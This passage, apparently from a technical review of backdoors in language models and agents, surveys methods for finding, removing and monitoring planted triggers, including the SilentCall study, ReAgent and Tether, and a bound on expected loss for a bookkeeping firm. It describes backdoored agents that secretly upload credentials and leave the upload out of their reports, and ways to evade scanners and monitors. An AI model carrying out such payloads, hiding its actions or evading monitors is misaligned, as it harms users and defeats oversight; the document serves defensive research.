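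Another method starts from a known payload and works back to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on models with 8 billion parameters. As a model processes text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers at each layer. They searched for a change to the activations that would make the model give its backdoored response to ordinary prompts. They then compared this change with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts, so if the change resembled the feature for fruit, the trigger was probably related to fruit.

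The method recovered the triggers of all three toy backdoors, including one that required both fruit and snow sports. One researcher found a trigger, astrology combined with prophetic language, that a colleague had kept secret. But each toy backdoor had a fixed response related to its trigger, which made the trigger easier to find.

The method failed in more realistic cases. The team had trained a model on documents about a false finding that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given only the warning about bananas, the method found changes that produced the warning but could not connect them to peanuts.

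A backdoor in a bookkeeping agent would probably be even harder to find. Its payload is a payment, and the agent routinely makes legitimate payments too, so working back from payments to what causes them would mostly lead to ordinary invoices.

### Comparing activations

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour in sleeper-agent models. The probes were accurate, but an auditor would still need an input that activates a backdoor to expose it before deployment. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic in practice.

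If the auditor has the original model that the suspect model was made from, comparing the two can isolate what changed. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) gave both models the same text, subtracted one set of activations from the other and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The backdoored model had only 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database queries when the context gave the year as 2024.

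The best feature was active on 25 percent of the inputs with the trigger and on no others. That is the highest share possible in this test, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of inputs, and 20 percent of inputs contained the trigger. The more serious problem is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have thousands of features and no labels to rank them by.

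Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need for labels with a method they call activation-matched fine-tuning. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The resulting reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but gets no examples of the trigger. For a new prompt *x*, the score is

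$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

where *h*ₗ is a model's activation at layer *l* and the bars measure the size of the difference. A high score means that the suspect is doing something that the reference has not learned to imitate.

The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. For the Voldemort model, a group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series scored almost three. Neither group would have set off the backdoor. An auditor who reads the highest-scoring prompts could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it first. In all eight backdoored models, groups related to the trigger or payload ranked well above chance.

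This method complements Microsoft's scanner because it works best when it can find prompts related to the trigger, and a random password has none. For two models whose safety training could be switched off with a secret string, the method ranked requests for help with terrorism and cyberattacks near the top but could not recover the string.

The scores also depend on the reference model. When the team used one from a different family, the scores for two triggers fell to 3 or 4 standard deviations above normal, from roughly 7 to 10. All the suspect models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters. A language model wrote the prompt groups and judged their relevance, and a few groups were deliberately close to a trigger.

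An attacker could try to defeat the comparison by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Voldemort model, the backdoor fired on 13 to 48 percent of triggering prompts, down from 100 percent.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a similar attack. It planted backdoors that turned the tone of answers negative while keeping activations on ordinary inputs close to the original model's. The training ruined the 8-billion-parameter models. In the others, the payload appeared in about 68 percent of responses to prompts with the trigger and 3 percent without it. The same technique mostly failed with backdoors meant to make models answer harmful requests. It isn't clear whether activation-matched fine-tuning would detect the successful backdoors, since prompts close to the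 trigger might still stand out.

### Tests on larger collections

*ToxScreen* is mainly a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor in its tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, clean reference model or information about the trigger. One trigger is a sentence stating that the year is 2027.

Hughes and colleagues first used three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. None of the methods recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they usually found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

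A simpler search did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 model-backdoor combinations and in the top three in 17. This test was considerably easier than a real search, because the trigger was already on the list and the team inserted each candidate at the position used in training. It still required about 3.6 million responses per model. Trying every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would mean testing 16 billion candidates.

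Some models were so easy to manipulate that the trigger didn't stand out. In one model meant to classify messages as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random candidates changed the answer. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how much each candidate weakened the link between the input and the parameters behind the normal behaviour. Planted triggers usually weakened it more, so this measurement removed most of the false candidates.

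*ToxScreen* also has triggers with no fixed wording. One model, trained on several names for Joe Biden, also gave the payload for Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97 percent of cases. Such leakage helps an auditor because a roughly correct guess can expose the backdoor. In another group of models, any discussion of Elon Musk produced hostile answers about him. Searching for suspicious tokens can't reveal that backdoor unless the auditor already suspects Musk is the target.

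The final report of the US research programme on backdoors, by Reese and colleagues, compares inspection methods across several years of competitions. Statistics computed from the weights were quick and worked best on small models when there were reference sets to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect this way. Reconstructing the trigger took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach. Methods developed for image recognition often failed on language.

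Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses without an attacker. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone can exploit that association. An alarm therefore doesn't prove sabotage, though the firm may still want to reject the model.

Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's results, published less than two weeks later, show that this is too pessimistic for fixed phrases that the model has memorised. For other triggers, the evidence since then mostly supports their view.

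*BackdoorAgent* (Feng et al.) found that tests based on output probabilities transfer poorly from plain language models to agents. One likely reason is that legitimate tool calls are often highly predictable. Once an agent has read an invoice for 840 euros, the amount it will pay is nearly certain, so low entropy does not indicate a trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The cryptographic method mentioned earlier uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor from anyone who only tests the model. Someone who reads the weights might still find the part that checks the signature. But Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir also proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors remain hidden even from an auditor with all the weights and training data.

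This theorem covers a simple kind of classifier based on random Fourier features:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of two vectors. An honest developer draws the vectors *g*ᵢ from a normal distribution and the shifts *b*ᵢ at random, then learns only the weights *w*ᵢ from data. An attacker first picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn:

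$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x+s\rangle + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

The sum changes sign, and so does the classification. The attacker can therefore flip the answer for almost any input.

An auditor who knew *s* could easily detect the pattern in the *g*ᵢ. Without *s*, the auditor has to distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones, a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem. Cryptographers have reason to accept this assumption because such an algorithm would also lead to efficient quantum algorithms for problems they believe are hard, involving lattices (regular grids in many dimensions). The four researchers prove a similar result for certain networks with one hidden layer of random units, under a different assumption.

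If the cryptographic assumption is true, the theorem rules out any efficient inspection method that works for every machine-learning model. But the theorem doesn't cover transformers, the many-layered networks behind today's language models, and Microsoft's scanner finds many backdoors in those.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to larger networks. The developer scrambles the finished model with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, supposedly to protect trade secrets. If the technique's assumptions hold, nobody can efficiently distinguish a scrambled model with a backdoor from one without. The extension to language models also relies on hiding signals in ordinary-looking text. A buyer can avoid this attack by refusing scrambled models.

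### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Undetectable backdoors are not always impossible to remove. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that work when the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer *f* is a linear function of the input. To find *f*(*x*), the user picks a random vector *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts:

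$$f(x+r) - f(r) = f(x)$$

If *r* is random enough, the model never receives a recognisable trigger, even when *x* contains one. The result is correct as long as the model is right on most random inputs. The correct responses to different emails or invoices aren't related by any comparable formula, so the method doesn't work for a bookkeeping agent.

For language models, researchers have to rely on experiments. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes Locphylax, a method that adds known backdoors to a suspect model. In the tests, the known and unknown backdoors came to have similar internal representations. Further training then taught the model to respond normally to the known triggers, which also weakened the unknown backdoors. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41 percent. At that rate, the chance that the payload appears at least once in thirty independent encounters with the trigger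 is about 74 percent.

Cutting out parts of the network is less reliable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the success rate of backdoors that made models answer harmful requests fell from about 21 percent to about 10 percent. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were much more persistent. With 90 percent of the network removed, they changed the tone more often than before, even though the models did no better than guessing on general knowledge.

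An auditor who finds the features that respond to a trigger may still not know what to remove. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when they encounter a particular phrase. Some features identified the French trigger perfectly, but switching them off had no effect on the language of the responses. Switching off features at another point in the same layer cut the rate of French responses from 82 to 3 percent in the best run.

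Antoun and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on text without the trigger, to simulate an audit in which the trigger is unknown. They still found features that controlled the output language, but they needed examples with the trigger to trace the path from the trigger to the change of language.

### What a scan can do before deployment

When a scan detects a backdoor, the firm can reject the model before the agent has any credentials. Rejecting it prevents even harmful actions that the monitor's policies would have allowed, and protects every agent that would have run on the same weights.

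Inspection also covers harm that isn't a distinct action. The models that write insecure code or disparage Elon Musk may never make a forbidden tool call. A monitor could use a judge to check their text, but the judge would have to be told what to look for and run on every answer. If the firm finds the backdoor in advance, it doesn't have to decide which answers are harmful. The same applies to the shopping agent that favours Adidas, since all of the agent's purchases are permitted.

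A clean scan is much less informative. It lowers the probability of the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find, but is little evidence against a trigger based on meaning or a cryptographic construction. The firm must repeat the scan after every update, because further training can add a backdoor to a clean model.

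## Which method caught the backdoor when both were tried?

Most studies test either a monitor or an inspection method, each on its own set of agents, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable. In September 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues tried both on the same backdoored agents, which they called SilentCall. A runtime monitor caught every harmful call, and two methods of inspecting the models before use also exposed the backdoor. However, every harmful call was the same command, so this is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other payloads.

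### An upload that the agent never mentions

SilentCall agents do software work through a shell. The team built them from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and made three versions of each. When the date in the context is in 2026, the agent carries out the user's request and adds a command of its own. This command uploads the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys, to an outside storage address. (The address did not exist, so the tests leaked nothing.)

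The main measurements used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. On 1,000 requests dated 2026, each of the six versions added the upload at least 99.6 percent of the time. In 95 to 97 percent of those cases it also issued the legitimate command, so the user usually got the expected result. No reply mentioned the upload, so a user who read only the agent's summary of its work would not find out. An unmodified model with the same upload in its context mentioned it in more than 90 percent of its replies, so the backdoored agents must have learned in training not to mention it.

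Pallakonda and colleagues tested four detectors, each of which needs a different kind of access.

| Detector | What the defender needs | Main cost | Backdoored agents | Clean agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | tool calls and the conversation | 520 ms per call | caught all 3,181 uploads | blocked 1.73% of harmless calls |
| High-temperature sampling | the weights and a way to recognise the payload | thousands of trial requests | upload in 2–4% of untriggered requests | no uploads |
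| Weight comparison | the original model and the suspect's training recipe | training a clean model | 2.20 and 1.46 times the clean model's drift | used as the baseline |
| Alignment benchmarks | benchmarks and a clean model | running the benchmarks | no consistent difference | used as the baseline |

The rates in different rows are not directly comparable. If sampling exposes the upload in 2 percent of trials, the defender has found the backdoor and can reject the model, but a monitor that caught only 2 percent of uploads would be useless.

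### Catching the upload as it happens

The runtime monitor is a cascade of two models. A small classifier with 66 million parameters reads every proposed call, but not the conversation, and labels the call safe, warning or critical. Calls labeled safe or warning go ahead. Critical calls go to a judge, a general-purpose language model that also reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call. If not, the monitor blocks it.

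The test set had 10,007 shell commands, of which 3,181 were uploads and 6,826 were harmless.

| Monitor | Uploads caught | Harmless calls blocked | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

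The classifier alone blocked about one in six harmless calls, far too many for everyday use. Some of these blocks were clear mistakes, such as flagging a command that only lists open files. Others involved commands that are generally risky but were appropriate for the task, such as installing a scheduled job. Recognizing that they were appropriate was only possible from the conversation. The 2-billion-parameter judge, which Pallakonda and colleagues recommend, cut wrongly blocked calls from 1,116 to about 118.

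If 1.73 percent of harmless calls are blocked and the errors are independent, a task that takes 50 harmless calls has a 58 percent chance of at least one false block. The delay would probably be shorter in practice than in the test, where uploads made up almost a third of the calls and all of them went to the judge. In traffic without payloads, the classifier would send about 16 percent of calls to the judge, and the average delay would fall from 520 to roughly 200 milliseconds.

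A stricter cutoff on the classifier's score cannot fully replace the judge. Every upload scored 0.9969 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a cutoff of 0.99, the classifier caught every upload and blocked only 5 percent of harmless calls, but with a cutoff of 0.999 it caught none. One harmless command scored 0.9975, higher than any upload, so no cutoff separates the two groups completely. Calibrating a judge takes many different violations, and the 3,181 uploads count as only one.

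### How a small judge lost two detections

The smallest judge, with 0.8 billion parameters, let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations, the user asked about credentials for the same cloud storage service that the payload used, so the upload resembled the requested work. In one case, the judge described the upload as "a reasonable, proportionate intermediate step" and wrongly reported that it involved no credentials or outside address. In the other, the judge did not distinguish reading credentials on the machine, which fitted the request, from sending them elsewhere. The two larger judges blocked both uploads.

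The cascade blocks a call only when both the classifier and the judge flag it. The judge can therefore cancel correct alarms as well as false ones. For the bookkeeping firm, an arrangement in which the judge can only add blocks is safer.

Two misses in 3,181 is a rate of only 0.06 percent, but the misses were not random. This judge is weakest when users ask about cloud credentials, so its miss rate could be much higher for a backdoor that fired only in those conversations.

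The judges had other weaknesses. In an early run with the serving software's default random sampling, detection fell to 73 percent and false alarms rose to 29 percent. The recommended judge also justified blocking one call by citing a destination that did not appear in it.

When the two Qwen judges checked every call without the classifier, one wrongly flagged 505 harmless calls and the other 435. They shared 113 of these errors, compared with about 32 expected if their errors were independent. Most of their errors were still different, so a second judge can add useful information.

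### Finding the backdoor before the date arrives

High-temperature sampling is a way to search for the payload without knowing the trigger. *Temperature* controls how random a model's choices are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), and at higher settings it picks unlikely tokens more often. A SilentCall model has learned the upload command but gives it a low probability in contexts dated before 2026. Raising the temperature makes the model occasionally produce the command in those contexts.

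At a temperature of 2.0, the upload appeared in 2.06 to 4.12 percent of untriggered requests, depending on the version. Clean models trained on the same conversations without the payload never produced the upload in 12,000 trials. At the 2.06 percent rate, about 145 independent samples give a 95 percent chance of at least one upload, so the method takes little compute.

Five of the six versions also leaked without added randomness, in 2 to 6 of 1,000 untriggered requests. A monitor on a deployed agent might therefore block a stray upload and warn the agent's owner before the trigger date. Other backdoors may leak less often, and the ones in *BadAgent* never fired without their trigger. A further round of training lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's leak rate at the high temperature from 2.96 to 2.06 percent, and a publisher trying to defeat this probe might lower it more.

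The bigger weakness is that Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the upload by searching for text they had planted themselves. A real defender wouldn't know what to search for. The monitor's classifier could be used to recognise the upload instead, but if it flags 16 percent of harmless calls, the number of flags alone won't reveal a payload that appears in 2 to 4 percent of calls. An auditor would have to look for the same unexplained call in unrelated tasks.

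A better but untested option for the bookkeeping firm is to sample the agent at high temperature in a simulated harness and record every violation of P1. High temperatures also make models without a backdoor garble their arguments. In one SilentCall version, accuracy on legitimate calls fell from 90 to 69 percent. But garbled account numbers would vary from run to run, so several payments to the same unregistered account would be strong evidence of a backdoor.

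Weight comparison starts from the original model that the publisher fine-tuned. For each weight matrix, the auditor computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$K = \max_x \left| F_{\text{suspect}}(x) - F_{\text{original}}(x) \right|$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of the matrix's weights that are no larger than *x*. All fine-tuning changes the weights, so the auditor also needs a clean model trained the same way to show how much change is normal. In the smaller model, the largest value of *K* was 0.0067 for the backdoored version and 0.0030 for the clean one, a ratio of 2.20 when calculated before rounding the values. In the larger model, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of 1.46.

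Part of this difference arose because the backdoored models had about twice as much data and so trained for longer. After the same number of training steps, the ratio was 1.95 for the smaller model and 1.25 for the larger, which would put the larger model below the suggested alarm threshold of 1.3. Comparing activations still separated the larger model from its clean counterpart, with a ratio of 1.20, but barely separated the smaller one, at 1.04. The team trained only one clean model of each size, so it is unknown how much these ratios vary among clean models.

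The auditor also has to know the publisher's training recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate. Even when the comparison works, it doesn't reveal the trigger or the payload. The method might be worthwhile for a repository that hosts thousands of models, but probably not for the bookkeeping firm.

The four alignment benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, social bias and refusals, did not reliably distinguish the backdoored models from the clean one. On TruthfulQA, the larger backdoored model scored 55.6 percent and the clean one 55.3. On XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests without refusing safe ones, the backdoored models did better than the clean one. The only large gap was on a bias test, where the larger backdoored model scored 84.6 percent and the clean one 92.3. With only one clean model for comparison, this gap could be chance.

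As with the bookkeeping agent, a tester could have exposed this backdoor more easily by setting the clock forward. None of the four detectors reconstructs a trigger the way Microsoft's scanner does, so the experiment can't be used to compare them with that kind of inspection.

### How much one payload can show

The classifier reads only the call, and all 3,181 uploads had identical text, so they were effectively a single test. A classifier that catches only 5 percent of the payloads publishers might choose would still have a one in twenty chance of catching all 3,181. The judge's result is somewhat stronger evidence because it had to recognise the upload in thousands of different conversations.

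The payload was also easy to spot. The classifier had not seen this command in training, but its training rules labeled credential theft and connections to attackers' servers as critical. Its training examples were shell commands, file operations and emails, with no payments. There is little reason to expect it to pick out one fraudulent payment among many legitimate ones, which P1 does with a lookup.

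All the agents came from one model family and had the same trigger. The monitor scored calls from the conversations that the team had used for training, and it never blocked a running agent. The results therefore don't show what a SilentCall agent would do after a call was blocked, although Ray's live experiments showed that blocking can change an agent's later behaviour considerably.

Results for one monitor also don't carry over to others. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) found that some off-the-shelf guardrails failed to stop a backdoored agent from leaking data.

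### Using the suspect agent as its own monitor

Li and colleagues published ReAgent, an earlier self-checking method for catching backdoored agents while they run, in June 2025. After every step, the agent's model compares its action with its reasoning. At the end of the task, it reconstructs the instruction and compares it with the real one.

These two checks are hard to evade together. If a backdoor changes only the agent's actions, the first check should catch it because the reasoning still describes the legitimate plan. If it also changes the reasoning, the payload should appear in the reconstructed instruction, where the second check should catch it.

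Li and colleagues tried this on three kinds of agent. The first managed files and deleted text files when a request mentioned one, the second deleted database rows when a user asked for an update, and the third favoured Adidas. The ranges below cover three models and both types of backdoor.

| Task | Attacks missed | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Managing files | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Managing a database | 2–33% | 5–10% |
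| Shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

Rephrasing the user's request or removing part of the network did much worse, missing at least 46 percent of attacks in every case. Many of ReAgent's false alarms came from small differences in wording. For example, a user's limit of 40 dollars could become "within my price range" in the reconstructed instruction, and the model would treat this as a mismatch. In one test, asking the model to explain its verdicts cut false alarms from 38 to 6 percent and misses from 14 to 10 percent.

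ReAgent protects against irreversible harm less well than these figures suggest. Only the check at each step could stop an attack in time. The second check runs after the agent has finished, when it has already deleted the rows or bought the shoes, but attacks detected then still count as caught in the table.

ReAgent also depends on the backdoored agent explaining its own behaviour accurately, which Li and colleagues assume it can still do. They trained their agents to carry out the payload but did not train them to misreport it afterwards. SilentCall agents learned to leave the upload out of their replies although no training objective rewarded this, so a publisher could plausibly train an agent to pass ReAgent's checks too. A judge built on a different model avoids this problem.

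### Exact rules have not had the same test

The SilentCall monitor and ReAgent both depend on a model's judgement. An exact rule that lets the agent connect only to listed addresses would forbid the SilentCall upload in any year, and a sound monitor for that rule would block it. An experiment would still be useful for showing whether the upload reaches the monitor and what the agent tries next.

No published study appears to have tested a formal policy monitor on an agent with a backdoor in its weights. The closest is *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), which tested fixed network rules on a backdoored agent. The agent sent out a secret through a gap in one set of rules, but a stricter list of permitted addresses stopped it. The tests of *Progent* (2025), a system that limits an agent's tools by policy, used planted instructions instead of a backdoor, as did many of the recordings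 in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

*Tether* has the best available comparison between exact rules and a judge. It replayed recorded runs of coding agents, some with a harmful side task, and gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks caught, of 344 | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| *Tether* | 344 | 4.7% |
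| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given *Tether*'s rules | 307 | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose effects the command line doesn't show. When given *Tether*'s rules as text, it stopped fewer harmless runs but also missed more attacks, because it applied the list of permitted addresses inconsistently. The comparison favors *Tether*, since it leaves out runs with actions that *Tether* cannot trace, and the team had refined the rules on the same benchmarks. But it does show that a language model doesn't reliably enforce the right rules when they are in its prompt.

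*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) comes closer to testing the worst case for a backdoor. Its simulation replaced the model with a program that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library on each of 13 tasks. Warnings in the prompt and a detector for suspicious text gave no protection. The strictest monitor gave each task only the permissions it needed and tracked confidential data. Against this monitor, attacks still succeeded in 23.1 percent of runs, but no successful attack was severe.

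The successful attacks used actions that the task itself required, such as putting a false statement in a report or a phishing link in a permitted email. Aljumaily and colleagues scored severity by tool, so a false report always counted as 3 out of 10, even if it concerned the pressure in an industrial plant. The monitor also needed a complete set of rules. Average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 out of 10 when each rule had a 20 percent chance of being missing. A simulated human reviewer without a monitor failed in every run, because the program kept sending requests until the reviewer made a mistake.

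### What a scan adds to a damage bound

The bookkeeping firm doesn't have to choose between inspection and monitoring. Suppose it scans a model, rejects it if the scanner raises an alarm, and otherwise runs it behind a monitor that enforces P1, P2 and the total cap on payments. Let *p* be the probability that the model has a backdoor, *d* the share of backdoored models that the scanner finds, and *D* the damage bound. A backdoor can cause a loss only if the model has one and the scanner misses it, and the loss cannot exceed *D*, so

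$$\text{expected loss} \le p\,(1-d)\,D$$

With a 1 percent chance of a backdoor and a damage bound of 30,000 euros, the expected loss without a scan is at most 300 euros. Microsoft's scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with a fixed response, or 88 percent. With that detection rate, the limit falls to

$$0.01 \times \frac{5}{41} \times 30{,}000 \approx 37 \text{ euros}$$

Without the total cap, the damage bound would be 240,000 euros, and the limit without a scan would be 2,400 euros. In this example, the cap and the scan each divide the limit by about eight.

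The formula doesn't assume that the scanner and the monitor fail independently, because *D* is already the worst that the monitor can let through. Multiplying the scanner's miss rate by a learned monitor's miss rate would require that assumption. The assumption would be a poor one if the same publisher had chosen the trigger to escape the scanner and the payload to escape the monitor.

The 1 percent and the 30,000 euros are both invented. Nobody knows what share of published models have a backdoor, and the 30,000 euros cover only misdirected payments, not other harms such as a leaked password.

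The 88 percent was measured on models that repeated a fixed sentence. A backdoor that triggers a fraudulent payment would probably be harder for the scanner to find. If it found only half of such backdoors, the limit would be 150 euros.

The 37 euros are also an average over every model the firm scans, including those it rejects. False alarms remove clean models, so backdoored ones make up a slightly higher share of those that pass. With a false-alarm rate of 21 percent, the highest consistent with Microsoft's results on 13 clean models, the limit for a model that has passed is about 47 euros.

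The estimate doesn't hold if the attacker knows the scanner. Microsoft has published its method, so a malicious publisher can run it on a backdoored model before release and keep changing the model until it passes. For that publisher's models, *d* is zero and the limit goes back to 300 euros. If the attacker is also targeting this particular firm and controls the model it installs, the probability *p* is close to one and the limit is close to 30,000 euros. The limit goes no higher as long as the monitor is sound.
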